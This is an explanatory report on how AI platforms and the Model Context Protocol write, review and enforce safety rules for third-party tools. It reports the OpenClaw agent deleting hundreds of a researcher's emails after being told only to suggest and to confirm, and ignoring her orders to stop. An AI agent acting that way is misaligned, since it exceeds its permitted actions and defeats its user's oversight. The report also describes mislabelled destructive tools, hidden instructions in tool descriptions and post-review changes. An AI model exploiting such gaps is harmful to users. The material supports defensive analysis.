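# Safety requirements that AI platforms write for developers but do not enforce

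## Platforms, developers and the kinds of written safety requirement

AI companies let outside developers build on their models. A developer can publish a tool that ChatGPT or Claude calls, write instructions that an AI agent follows, set up a custom chatbot, or build a product around a model that someone else runs. The platform operator is the company or body that runs the model service, the directory of add-ons or the technical standard, and it writes rules for the developers who build on it. Many of these rules concern the safety of end users, such as requirements to get consent before sending data anywhere, describe a tool truthfully, and ask before deleting anything. A stated requirement is a safety rule of this kind written into documentation or terms of use. Platform operators build some stated requirements into their software, review developers' work against others, and rely on developers'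 good faith for the rest.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to tidy a mailbox, expecting a list of suggestions. Instead, the assistant uses a mail tool written by a third party and calls its delete function several hundred times, erasing the user's mail.

Something close to this happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab. According to ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails*, she had asked OpenClaw, an AI agent that handles email and calendars, only to suggest what to delete or archive. She had also told it to confirm before acting. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of messages. Krebs on Security (2026) described screenshots in which she ordered it to stop. The orders had no effect, and she ran to her Mac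 mini to halt it by hand. Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". She had tried the agent on a small test mailbox, and her real one was too large for the instructions that had worked there. Her safeguard was an instruction in a chat, and nothing in the software blocked deletions until she confirmed them.

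In the invented case of the third-party mail tool, at least six parties could have prevented the loss. The model provider could have trained the model to stop and ask before deleting in bulk. The host application, which runs the model and connects it to tools, could have required the user to confirm every deletion. The directory where the user found the tool could have tested it and refused to list it. The tool's publisher could have made "delete" move messages to a bin for thirty days. If a company (an integrator) had combined the model and the tool into a mail product, it could have left out the delete function. The user could have granted read access only. Workplaces add a seventh party, the administrator, who can disable an app for everyone in a ChatGPT workspace, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*. Some companies hold several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, provides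 the model, runs the host application and keeps the directory. Where the roles are split, each party can reasonably assume that another has dealt with the problem.

### How a model calls a tool

A language model on its own produces only text. Even if that text contains a valid instruction, another process has to carry it out, as OpenAI noted in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023). In practice, that process is the host application.

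Most current systems handle the exchange through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. A program that offers tools is an MCP server, and the application running the model, called the host, opens a separate connection, or "client", to each server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out the sequence. The client first requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the inputs it accepts. A weather tool, for instance, accepts a location as a city name or zip code. The host passes this material to the model with the user's request. The model's output then names a tool and fills in the inputs, the client sends the call, and the server runs its code and returns a result. The host passes the result to the model, which either answers the user or calls another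 tool.

The tool's publisher writes its description, and the model selects a tool largely based on that description. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) found the same dependence in the ChatGPT plugins of 2023. The file that introduced a plugin had one description for the user and another for the model, so the text a person read before installing the plugin could differ from the text that later steered the model.

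In ordinary software, a library function runs only where a programmer has written an explicit call to it. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, point out that a host application has no such control over tools by default, because the model determines which tool to call and when. The host application is the last place where anyone on the user's side can use conventional, predictable code to stop a bad call before it reaches someone else's program.

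### What developers build, and who runs it

Developers can connect their work to a model in several ways, which differ in who runs the code and therefore in what a platform operator can see.

| What the developer builds | What it consists of | Who runs the code |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugin (2023 type) | A descriptive file and a web service | The developer, on its own server |
| MCP server | A program that offers tools | The user, if it runs locally; otherwise the developer or a hosting company |
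| Skill | A folder of written instructions, often with scripts | The agent, on the user's machine or in the platform operator's cloud |
| Connector | A link from an assistant to an outside service, such as a file store | The outside service at one end, the host application at the other |
| Custom chatbot | Instructions for an existing assistant, sometimes with calls to an outside service | The platform operator; the developer runs any outside service |
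| Product built on a model's API (direct access for programs) | A complete application | The integrator; the model provider runs only the model |

A skill is a set of files, so a platform operator that hosts it can read every line before listing it. With a remote MCP server, the operator sees only the inputs and outputs, because the code runs on a machine that the publisher controls and can change at any time. MCP also allows the set of tools that a server offers to change over time. With direct API access, the model provider sees even less in one respect. It receives the prompts and returns the outputs but never sees the integrator's user interface, so it cannot tell from that traffic whether the product has a "confirm" button.

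The names have changed with the products. OpenAI launched ChatGPT plugins on 23 March 2023 with a dozen partners, including Expedia and Slack, and by 6 June Iqbal and colleagues had 268 plugins to analyse. Late that year OpenAI introduced custom chatbots, which it called GPTs. Users had made more than 3 million of them (OpenAI, *Introducing the GPT Store*) by the time the GPT Store opened on 10 January 2024 (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Launches GPT Store, Review System, Management Tools*). Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. OpenAI launched "apps" inside ChatGPT in October 2025 and opened an app directory to outside submissions that December (OpenAI, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). It also renamed its existing connectors "apps" (Windows Report, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT App Directory and Opens Apps SDK in Preview*). In July 2026 it merged these apps with the add-ons for Codex,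 its coding agent, and returned to the name "plugins". A plugin is now a bundle that can include skills and an MCP server, according to the software company Alpic. OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs and suggests plugins as the replacement (OpenAI, *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*); Digital Matters' *Custom GPT Retirement on December 11* (2026) gives the date in its title. MCP reached its fifth release on 28 July 2026, by which time developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

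### Five levels of enforcement

In the mailbox example, how much the rule "ask the user before an irreversible action" helps the user depends on what, if anything, enforces it.

A platform may only state a safety requirement in its documentation, without enforcing it. One developer might read the requirement and add a confirmation step before their mail tool deletes messages, while another never opens the page. Users can't tell whether their tool has that step until the first time it goes to delete something.

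A requirement may be attested, which means that the developer has declared that it is met. MCP has a small built-in version of this called the tool annotation, a label that a publisher uses to declare, for example, that a tool only reads data or that it can destroy something. Model Context Protocol (2026) stressed in a March blog post that all such labels are hints and are not guaranteed to be accurate. A tool without labels counts as potentially destructive by default, so a host application that asks before destructive calls will also ask before calling an unlabelled delete function. But if the publisher has marked that function as read-only, by mistake or on purpose, the same application deletes the mail without asking. An attestation still gives the user some protection, because a false label is on record and a platform operator can remove a tool for it.

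In entry review, a reviewer checks a tool before the platform lists it. The reviewer might install the mail tool, request a deletion and see whether the tool asks for confirmation. This would keep out tools that never ask, but it covers only the version the reviewer saw. For the GPT Store, OpenAI had builders verify a name or a website, and it combined human and automated review of the chatbots themselves. Verifying a name helps trace a builder after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't show how a chatbot behaves.

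Monitoring after listing covers tools that change later. The operator rescans listed tools, collects complaints and removes tools that break the rules. Iqbal and colleagues note that OpenAI told plugin developers in 2023 that it would remove plugins that changed, and GPT Store users could report a chatbot. Monitoring is a weak way to enforce a rule about irreversible actions, because the evidence that protects other users comes from the first people to lose their mail, who do not get it back.

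Runtime enforcement is a technical control that stops or limits the forbidden action while the software runs. Here the delete call waits until the user clicks, regardless of what the publisher declared or what the model has lost track of. Majeed and colleagues describe two host applications whose code shows the difference. NextChat passes the model's request straight to the tool and logs it. ChatMCP opens a dialog that the user must answer with "allow" or "cancel" before anything is sent. Yue's instruction to her agent may have felt like the protection ChatMCP provides, but it reached only the model and worked only as long as the model followed it.

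OpenAI applied different levels of control to its first plugins. Runtime controls limited OpenAI's own browsing plugin to the type of web request that fetches a page, so it could not submit a form, and cut OpenAI's code-running plugin off from the internet. For third-party plugins, OpenAI enforced a few limits in software, such as confining each plugin's communication to the plugin's own root domain. It required developers to ask users before altering their data and to build the confirmation step themselves.

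Runtime enforcement can depend on weaker levels without anyone noticing. To ask only before irreversible actions, a host application has to know which actions are irreversible, and often its only information is the publisher's own label. It could ask before every call instead, but then tidying up four hundred messages would produce four hundred dialogs, and few people would read more than the first hundred. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that, under the July 2026 revision of the standard, a tool may also pause during a call to ask the user for confirmation. This helps only when the publisher is careful.

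### "Must", "should" and the reasons a rule goes unenforced

Writers of technical specifications use "must" and "should" in a narrow sense that comes from a memo for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. The memo, *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), defines MUST as an absolute requirement of the specification. An implementer may ignore a SHOULD if there are valid reasons in particular circumstances, after understanding and weighing the consequences, and the product still conforms. *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017) clarified that the words have these meanings only in capitals, and that a text can set binding rules without using the key words.

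The Model Context Protocol (MCP) adopts the definitions in both memos, which apply only to words in capitals. Its rule that host applications must obtain the user's consent before invoking any tool has been in the specification since the first version, Model Context Protocol (2024), but the "must" is in lower case. The capitalised sentence on the same subject uses SHOULD, and so only recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call. Majeed and colleagues write that the standard specifies no approval mechanism, which slightly overstates the gap, since it recommends one. But a developer who follows the definitions can ship a host application with no confirmation step and still claim to follow MCP.

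A capitalised MUST in a specification does not mean that anyone checks compliance. Alvestrand (2004) wrote in *IETF Mission Statement* that an IETF standard implies no attempt to police its use and commits only those who say they follow it. MCP is not an IETF standard, but it uses the IETF's vocabulary, and the same point applies.

Some rules go unenforced because the body that wrote them has no means of enforcing them. A message that calls a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) contains the tool's name, its inputs and some technical details about the client. The message looks the same whether the user clicked "allow" or was never asked. The specification therefore states that MCP "cannot enforce" its consent principles at the level of the protocol, and the 2026 draft keeps that sentence. When the July revision came out, Maxim Zavodchik of the security company Akamai told SecurityWeek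 that critical security boundaries now depend entirely on how developers implement them. The company that writes the host application can still enforce the consent principles, because it can make a dialog box appear, which the protocol cannot do.

Other rules can be enforced, but only with a lot of work. Someone has to talk with a custom chatbot at some length to learn whether it follows them, and again after each edit. Not all of the 3 million early GPTs were public, but testing even a small fraction would have kept a large staff busy. Automated review takes less work but misses things that a patient tester would find.

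Some rules are easy to check, yet nobody checks them. A script can test in seconds whether a plugin uses an encrypted connection or whether its privacy policy link works. Iqbal and colleagues concluded that OpenAI was not fully enforcing even its modest restrictions on plugins in 2023, but their evidence was weak, consisting of anecdotes posted online and the experience of some developers. An outsider who finds that a listed tool breaks a written rule usually cannot tell why the platform did not enforce it. Finding out requires comparing the rule with what the platform operator discloses about its reviews and considering what a check would have involved.

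## What the platforms' documents require and what the platforms check

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft publish their rules for developers on web pages that they sometimes rewrite within months, so the documents used here are listed with their dates. For ChatGPT, they are OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, which contain the requirements, as they stood in October 2026, and its security advice in *Security & Privacy*, from November. For Claude, they are Anthropic's Software Directory Policy, as it stood in August 2026, and a checklist, from November, of what Anthropic looks for in a submission. The MCP rules are those of the July 2026 revision. Microsoft's page on confirmation prompts for Copilot plugins is older, from November 2025, and covers only "API plugins", which then worked only inside declarative agents, the versions of Copilot that a developer sets up for a particular job.

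The directory rules apply only to publishers who want a listing. Anyone else can share a server's address, and Claude users on a paid plan can add it as a custom connector. Anthropic says that listed and custom connectors use the same technology. A server that fails the directory's review can therefore still reach users, though they have to hear of it somewhere else.

### Ten requirements and how far each company enforces them

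Ten requirements appear in most of these documents. The levels below are based on what OpenAI and Anthropic publish about their checks, and either company may check more than it publishes. Several entries combine two levels. For instance, it is much easier to check that a privacy policy exists than that the publisher follows it.

| Requirement | Who must act | ChatGPT directory | Claude directory |
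|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate tool descriptions | Tool publisher | Entry review | Entry review by automatic scan; hands-on tests only for the Verified label |
| Correct tool annotations | Tool publisher | Entry review, automated, with appeals | Entry review for missing labels; largely attestation for whether they are true |
| Minimal data collection | Tool publisher | Entry review of the inputs a tool asks for; stated only for what the server keeps | The same, plus runtime enforcement for IP addresses and user IDs |
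| Privacy policy | Tool publisher | Entry review that one exists; stated only that the publisher follows it | Entry review that one exists; attestation that the publisher follows it |
| Human confirmation of irreversible actions | Tool publisher and host application | Stated for the publisher; runtime prompts that take the publisher's label into account | Runtime enforcement, but only for tools with a "destructive" label |
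| Input checks on the server | Tool publisher | Stated only | Stated; the tests for the Verified label may reveal some failures |
| Authentication | Tool publisher | Entry review with a test login; stated only for permission checks on each call | Entry review with a test login; runtime enforcement of the user's sign-in |
| No hidden instructions | Tool publisher | Entry review, partly by automatic scan | Entry review by automatic scan |
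| No harmful change after review | Tool publisher | Monitoring: automated checks on updates | Monitoring at Anthropic's discretion |
| Verified identity | Tool publisher | Entry review | Largely attestation |

The publisher has to act in all ten rows, and shares that duty with the host application in one. Platform operators enforce requirements at runtime only where something passes through their own software on its way to the publisher.

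For example, OpenAI tells publishers not to request the full conversation, a precise location or any field "just in case". It also bars plugins from collecting payment card data, health information, government identifiers and passwords. A scanner can read the list of inputs that a tool accepts, so it would easily catch a field called "chat_history". Catching a field called "context", with a description that tells the model to paste in everything the user has mentioned, takes more judgement. OpenAI cannot see what happens to the data after it reaches the publisher's server. Anthropic has similar rules and also bars software from querying Claude's memory, chat history or the user's files. It can enforce part of this itself by withholding data. Anthropic stated in April 2026 that it does not forward users' IP addresses or user IDs to MCP servers, so a publisher who wants to identify users has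 to ask them to sign in.

The companies differ more on identity. OpenAI accepts submissions only from individuals or organisations that it has verified. Anthropic's policy requires publishers to verify that they own or control every domain their software connects to, but Anthropic does not ask for the usual technical proof, a record in the domain's settings or a file at a fixed address on the site. The open MCP Registry, a separate public list of servers, does ask for it. Anthropic's checklist includes a test of whether the server's domain matches the service, which should stop a crude impostor but would do less against someone who had registered a convincing domain name.

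A contract can also back an attestation. Under the directory terms of June 2026, a publisher warrants to Anthropic that the software complies with the policy and agrees to cover any claims that arise from it. These terms give a solvent company a reason to read the policy carefully, but they do much less to deter a publisher whom nobody could find afterwards.

Neither company describes a test of whether servers validate their inputs. OpenAI asks publishers to validate every input on their own server, even when the model supplied it, because an attacker's text can influence what the model sends. A reviewer would have to send a server bad inputs to find out whether it does this. Anthropic asks that servers return useful error messages and not silently accept invalid data, but it lists this under functional quality.

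### How a publisher's label decides whether Claude asks

MCP has had tool annotations since March 2025. Apart from a display title, there are four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes destroy anything, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool interacts with an open-ended set of external sources, such as the web.

During the original review of the annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it could not trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. Model Context Protocol recounts that the designers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. Under the July 2026 text, clients MUST consider annotations untrusted unless they come from trusted servers, but the rule does not define a trusted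 server.

Anthropic uses the labels to set permissions. Every tool in a submission must have a title and whichever hint applies. According to the checklist, "Read-only tools can run without per-call confirmation, and destructive tools always prompt."

Take an invented mail tool called "clean_up_inbox", which deletes newsletters more than a year old. Its publisher has labelled it read-only.

1. The publisher submits the server. Anthropic's automatic scan finds a title and a hint on the tool, so the submission does not fail for missing annotations.
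2. Anthropic lists the server in its directory.
3. A user connects it and signs in to a mail account, granting the access that the server requests.
4. The user asks Claude which newsletters are worth keeping, and the model selects "clean_up_inbox".
5. Claude's software looks up the label, finds "read-only", and can send the call without asking.
6. The publisher's server deletes the mail.

If the label had been truthful, a dialog box would have appeared at step 5 and the user could have refused. That dialog box is runtime enforcement, but the publisher decides whether it appears.

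A scan might still catch the mistake at the first step if the tool's description is "Deletes old newsletters", because that conflicts with the read-only label. But a description such as "Reviews your inbox for newsletters" agrees with the label, and only the code on the publisher's machine, which Anthropic cannot read, contradicts them. Somebody then has to run the tool on a mailbox with mail in it and check what is left. Anthropic's reviewers could do this, because publishers must supply a fully populated test account, but they test each tool only when they consider a connector for the Verified label. Even then, a reviewer who looked only at the tool's reply might see a sensible list of newsletters and pass the tool.

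Step 3 can protect the user whether or not the label is accurate. If the mail provider offers read-only access and the user grants nothing more, the provider will refuse the deletion whatever the publisher declared. MCP's maintainers recommend this kind of control. In their March 2026 post, they note that a server can claim to be read-only "and delete your files anyway", and that anyone who needs a guarantee should get it from network controls or a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running software). But step 3 relies on the user noticing, on a sign-in page, that a tool for reviewing newsletters wants permission to delete them.

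A publisher can mislabel a tool without lying. Anthropic asks for the destructive hint on tools that "modify or delete data". OpenAI asks for it on tools whose changes may be destructive or irreversible, such as deleting, overwriting, cancelling or sending something that can't be recalled, but not on tools that only add something. A tool that puts a coloured tag on a message modifies data, so it seems to be destructive by Anthropic's wording but not by OpenAI's, and a publisher who runs one server for both directories has to choose between them. OpenAI also warns that an action can be destructive even if it can be undone. A publisher whose delete function moves mail to a bin for thirty days might well have assumed otherwise.

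Both companies make the labels more meaningful by banning certain general-purpose tools. A label applies to a whole tool, so a tool that can send any request, reading in one call and deleting in the next, cannot be labeled accurately. Anthropic rejects tools that accept both reading and writing requests, even if the description explains which is which. OpenAI forbids generic tools that give access to operations its reviewers have not seen individually. Reviewers can often check compliance from the list of tools alone, and the rules remove the easiest way to hide a delete function.

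Claude relies on labels, as other clients do. Model Context Protocol reports that clients most often use annotations to decide when to ask for confirmation, and that most clients treat a server as trusted once it is installed. Anthropic's practice looks similar, since a connector's tools run the same way whether or not the connector has the Verified label. Claude complies with MCP's rule on untrusted annotations if a user's decision to connect is enough to make a server trusted. Anthropic advises users to connect only to servers from developers they trust, which leaves that judgement to the people who know least about the server.

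There is still a reasonable case for using the labels. Most publishers presumably don't want to delete anyone's mail, and their labels spare users many unnecessary dialogs. A missing label is also fairly safe if the client follows the cautious defaults, although according to the MCP post, clients vary in how strictly they do so. The labels fail when users most need them, which is when a publisher is careless or dishonest about a destructive tool.

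### Who asks the user at OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's guidelines address this weakness. They say that annotations "inform client safeguards" but do not replace authentication, input checks or human confirmation for irreversible operations, so even a correctly labeled tool still needs these protections.

It is less clear how the publisher should get the confirmation. On its security page, OpenAI tells developers to require human confirmation for irreversible operations and to use the host's confirmation prompts for destructive actions. The host is ChatGPT, whose safeguards use the publisher's annotations. If a publisher accidentally mislabels a delete function and relies on ChatGPT to request confirmation, the user may not be asked to confirm the deletion.

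Publishers can build their own confirmation step. OpenAI blocks the browser's standard pop-up dialogs inside a plugin's interface, but a publisher can put a button in the plugin's panel. The July revision of MCP also lets a tool ask the user a question during a call, if the host application supports it, and this needs no label. In the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase welcomed this as a way for Supabase's tools to check with the user before running a query that would delete data.

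The same security page suggests writing warnings such as "Do not use to delete records" into tool descriptions. These warnings may reduce accidents, but they are instructions to the model, as was Summer Yue's request that her agent confirm before acting.

Microsoft's default is stricter. Before Copilot sends any data to a plugin, it shows the user the data and asks them to allow or decline. For requests that only fetch data, the user can also choose "always allow", and Copilot then stops asking for that operation. For requests that create, change or delete something, Copilot normally omits that option and asks every time.

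Developers can change this for individual operations. Microsoft gives the example of a plugin that creates reminders. Creating a reminder is a write, so Copilot would ask each time, but the developer can mark the operation as not consequential, which makes "always allow" appear. Microsoft writes that, as a rule, developers should mark any action with side effects as consequential, but the page describes no check that they do. If a developer marked a delete operation as not consequential, Copilot would still ask until the user clicked "always allow", whereas the mislabelled tool in Claude can run without asking even once.

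The developer can also rewrite the question. Microsoft asks that the text indicate what the function does, but the question for a delete function could read "Do you want to tidy your inbox?" The user would still see the data about to be sent, though this might be only a list of message numbers. If the developer supplies no text, Copilot shows the function's description, which can easily be wrong by mistake. In Microsoft's own sample code, the description of the function for creating a reminder reads "Create a new budget with a specified name and due date".

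### What reviewers and scanners reject

Anthropic enforces some of its rules by rejecting submissions. In April 2026 it said that missing tool annotations were the most common reason for rejecting or delaying a submission, accounting for 30% of rejections. Anthropic rejects these submissions immediately, and the publisher has to change the code before trying again. Anthropic did not give the number of submissions, so the figure can't show how many publishers leave the annotations out. It also immediately rejects local connectors, which run on the user's computer, if they lack a privacy policy.

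A script can do both of these checks because they only test whether something is present, so a false "read-only" label passes.

Under Anthropic's checklist, a tool description also fails if it contains hidden or encoded instructions, tells Claude to fetch instructions from elsewhere, interferes with other tools or promotes a product. The checklist also bans whole categories of connector, including those that transfer money and those that generate images or video with AI. The ban on transfers is probably the most effective safety rule on the checklist, because it excludes the tools whose mistakes would cost users the most, and a reviewer can usually apply it after reading the list of tools.

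According to OpenAI's *Submit plugins*, from August 2026, the submission portal first scans the publisher's MCP server and validates the names, descriptions and labels of its tools, and the review draws on the results. The scan takes the labels from the server, so the review covers the labels the server actually sends. If a label is wrong, OpenAI tells the publisher to correct it on the server, deploy the change and scan again. OpenAI also scans skills automatically. It rejects submissions for servers that require a login unless the publisher provides a working demo account with sample data.

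In the spring, OpenAI's *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup* announced that publishers had to explain their annotations before they could submit. By October OpenAI had dropped this requirement. Its automated review now flags annotations that look wrong, and publishers can appeal. Writing explanations made publishers think about each annotation and gave reviewers something to compare with the tool. The automated check is quicker and probably more consistent, but OpenAI has not published how many false annotations it catches.

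OpenAI's clearest runtime enforcement applies to the visual part of a plugin, such as a map or form in the chat, which it restricts regardless of the publisher's intentions. This part runs in a frame isolated from the rest of the page, and a content security policy lists the addresses the frame may contact. The frame can't read the user's clipboard. It can load other pages inside itself only if the publisher declares their sources and justifies them at submission, and OpenAI may then review the plugin more closely.

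However, these restrictions apply only inside the plugin's frame. If a plugin embeds another web page, that page follows its own policy, not the plugin's list of permitted addresses. OpenAI also says that code on the publisher's server has no network restrictions beyond those of the company hosting it. A tool that receives a user's mail through a call can send it anywhere from that server.

Claude has a similar control for links. When a connector tries to open a web address, Claude asks the user first, unless the publisher declared that address in the submission. The read-only label also lets a publisher remove a prompt, but with links a reviewer at least has a short list of addresses to look at.

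### The Verified, Community and Custom labels

In July 2026 Anthropic had more than 950 MCP servers in its directory. Each connector now has a label that shows how closely the company has looked at it.

| Label | What Anthropic has done | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Tested the tools for quality and compatibility, and found that the connector met the directory policy at the time | A checkmark |
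| Community | Screened the connector before listing it, without an in-depth review | A "Community" label, and a reminder before connecting |
| Custom | Nothing; the user added the connector by its address | A place under "Custom" in the settings |

To verify a connector, Anthropic's reviewers call each of its tools and see whether it works, while the code stays on the publisher's server. Anthropic states that verification "isn't a security audit", which would normally involve reading the code and trying to break in, or a guarantee of how the connector will perform. Someone who has not read the help page could easily think a checkmark next to a name means more than this.

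A new submission goes through the automatic scan and then, by default, into the directory as a Community connector. Anthropic may later pick it for Verified review if the listing looks highly useful to Claude users. An automated process makes that choice, and publishers cannot apply. This focuses reviewers' time on the connectors that will reach the most people, which makes sense for quality but is less obviously right for safety. A person may review a popular connector that looks up train times, while a rarely used one with permission to delete files gets only the scan.

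Anthropic includes every directory entry, including Community connectors, in its suggested connectors, which Claude recommends during a chat when they seem relevant. A user may first learn of a Community connector from Claude's recommendation, and only then see the reminder that nobody has reviewed it in depth. The labels affect some features, such as embedding websites, which only Verified connectors can do. Otherwise, a Community connector's tools have the same capabilities and access as those of any other connector the user approves.

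### Changes after the review

Both companies require a tool to keep following the rules after approval, but neither forbids publishers to change it. A ban on changes would also block security fixes.

In the OpenAI forum thread *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a developer, jbrodriguez, asked why a new tool description had not appeared in ChatGPT. The reply was that ChatGPT used a reviewed snapshot, so the publisher had to submit a new version and wait for approval to change a description, a name or the list of tools. That seems to be an older rule, because according to OpenAI's submission page, OpenAI now picks up changes to an MCP server automatically, and eligible updates go live once they pass automated checks.

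The snapshot improved safety because it stopped publishers from getting approval with a harmless description and then adding new instructions for the model. Under the current rule, the automated checks have to catch such changes. Neither arrangement covers the code behind the description. The publisher of "clean_up_inbox" could submit a version that only reads messages, pass every test, and add the deletion a month later without changing any text that OpenAI or Anthropic can see.

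Anthropic tells users that a developer can change a connector's tools at any time, and advises them to watch for unexpected changes in how the tools behave. In its directory policy, it promises "both initial and ongoing reviews". Under the terms that publishers accept, however, Anthropic may enforce its rules after listing by testing the software at any time and removing it for any reason, but it is "not obligated to monitor" the software.

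### What MCP requires and who can detect a breach

Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) also says that MCP cannot enforce its consent principles, but this admission covers only those principles. Syed (2026) makes a much broader claim in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, writing that the specification "does not define normative security requirements". That would mean it has no binding security rules at all. Syed's document is an Internet-Draft submitted to the IETF, a working paper with no formal standing, and it expired on 3 December 2026 after six months.

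As written, the claim is wrong. Model Context Protocol's page on tools uses a capitalised MUST to require every server to validate all inputs, implement proper access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitise what it returns. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) uses the word more than two dozen times. Syed wrote in June, before the July revision, but this does not explain the error. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) does not list the duties to check inputs and access tokens among the July changes, so they were almost certainly in the older text.

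The token rules work differently from the rules on consent. When a user signs in, the host application receives an access token, a string of characters that a server accepts as proof of permission. Under MCP, every server MUST check that a token was issued specifically for it. If a dishonest calendar server receives a token and tries it on the user's mail server, the mail server therefore refuses it with an error. Servers also MUST NOT pass a client's token on to other services.

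Another rule protects the sign-in itself. The host application receives a short-lived code, which it exchanges for the token, and a thief who intercepted the code could try to exchange it before the application does. With a method called PKCE, the application creates a secret at the start and sends only a scrambled version of it. It must send the original to redeem the code, so a thief who has only the code can't get the token. An MCP client MUST check that the sign-in service supports PKCE and MUST refuse to continue if it doesn't.

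In both cases, the other party to the exchange can see the breach and stop, so no directory or reviewer has to be involved as long as that party follows the specification. But the server that receives a call cannot see whether the user consented to it. The host application also cannot see whether the server checks its inputs, even though the specification requires these checks with a capitalised MUST.

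A narrower version of Syed's complaint is easier to defend. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes the whole sign-in system OPTIONAL and states only that web-based servers supporting it SHOULD conform to this part of the specification. The tools page requires "proper" access controls but does not define them, so the publisher of a server that is open to everyone could argue that none were needed. The page also requires servers to validate inputs without specifying what they should check for.

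One rule proposed in Syed's draft is more exact. Some tools fetch any web address they receive, so an attacker can use them to reach machines inside a company's private network. Syed would require the server to check the numerical address when it connects, because an attacker can make a name point to a harmless machine during an earlier check and to an internal one a second later. A tester can try that attack and see whether it succeeds. Syed has built a scanner that tries simpler attacks, including a direct request for a forbidden address and a redirect to one, but reports results only from servers set up for the test. Another proposed rule is already out of date because it forbids servers to handle tool calls before an opening handshake that the July revision abolished.

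The Model Context Protocol's maintainers tend to tighten their rules in stages. The July revision has clients check which sign-in service sent a reply, if the reply includes that information, to stop an attacker who controls one service from collecting codes meant for another. For now, the rules say only that services SHOULD include the information, and a client may continue without it if the service never advertised that it would provide it. The maintainers expect a later revision to change that SHOULD to a MUST, and they ask developers to prepare.

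Some host applications have moved ahead of the specification. A proposal to the MCP project sets out controls that a client MUST apply before it installs a server on the user's own machine with one click. Model Context Protocol records that the code editors Visual Studio Code and Cursor were already showing users a consent dialog before such installations when the proposal was written.

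## Measurements of tool servers and the applications that use them

Outsiders can test much of this without a platform operator's help. Thousands of publishers put their servers' code on GitHub, and a remote server may respond to anyone who finds its address. In 2026 several research groups used this access to measure how well MCP software matches its own descriptions and follows rules like those above. None of them sampled the ChatGPT or Claude directory, so their results describe the wider supply of tools. In *MCP-Eco*, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) report that they had gathered 78,302 candidate server projects by June, and they warn that this total includes only what their crawler found.

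### Tools whose code does not match their descriptions

A model chooses a tool by its description, so a wrong description can lead it to call the wrong tool. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. They used only Python servers, taken from a collection that Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) had assembled from six public marketplaces in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*.

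They treat a tool as a pair, T = (D, C). D is what the model can see: the tool's name, its input schema and its description in ordinary language. C is the code. D gives the claimed function, Φ_claim, and the disclosed effects, Ψ_claim. C gives the actual function, Φ_act, and the actual effects, Ψ_act. An effect is something the tool does to its surroundings besides returning an answer, such as writing a file or sending data elsewhere. A tool is inconsistent if

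(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) or (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

A tool is inconsistent with its description if its function differs from the claimed one or if it has an effect that the description leaves out. The test is stricter about functions than about effects. A description that claims either more or less than the tool does counts as inconsistent, but a tool passes if its description says it may write to the disk and it never does.

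Shi and colleagues divide the failures into seven subtypes, which they illustrate with a tool for searching files on the user's computer.

| Subtype | Example |
|---|---|
| Overclaimed function | The description promises local and cloud files, but the code searches only local ones |
| Undeclared function | The description mentions local files, but the code also searches cloud storage |
| Misclaimed function | The description promises a search, but the code deletes the file |
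| Ambiguous function | The description is "Process local files" |
| Undisclosed resource use | The code first builds an index of the whole disk |
| Undisclosed lasting change | The code opens the folder to every user of the machine |
| Undisclosed data leak | The code uploads the search query to a remote server |

Overclaiming was the most common, at 35.4% of cases. The four kinds of wrong function together made up 75.2%, and undisclosed effects made up the other 24.8%.

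Each inconsistent tool counts equally, although the consequences vary a great deal. One tool's description says that the user must explicitly approve each order to a trading exchange, but its code submits the order immediately. Another tool is described as converting PDF files locally but uploads them to an outside service. A third, harmless tool has the description "Process some data" but only puts two inputs into a fixed sentence.

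The team built an automated detector because 19,200 tools were too many to read by hand. A program finds each tool in the code, follows its function calls to a depth of three, and lists sensitive operations such as network requests. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then receives the tool's description and code with two separate prompts, one to confirm that they are consistent and the other to find an inconsistency. If the two answers differ, the model receives a third prompt to weigh them and decide whether the description and code are consistent.

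The detector's accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The team checked 400 tools by hand to calculate its precision (the share of flagged tools that really are inconsistent) and recall (the share of inconsistent tools that it flags). With the first prompt alone, recall was 47.21%. With the second alone, recall was 100%, but precision fell to 78.80%. The full procedure reached a precision of 96.00% and a recall of 97.46%.

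The detector flagged 1,907 of the 19,200 tools (9.93%). This slightly understates the problem, because 2,170 tools had no description and so could not fail the comparison. Among the 17,030 tools that had one, the detector flagged 11.20%.

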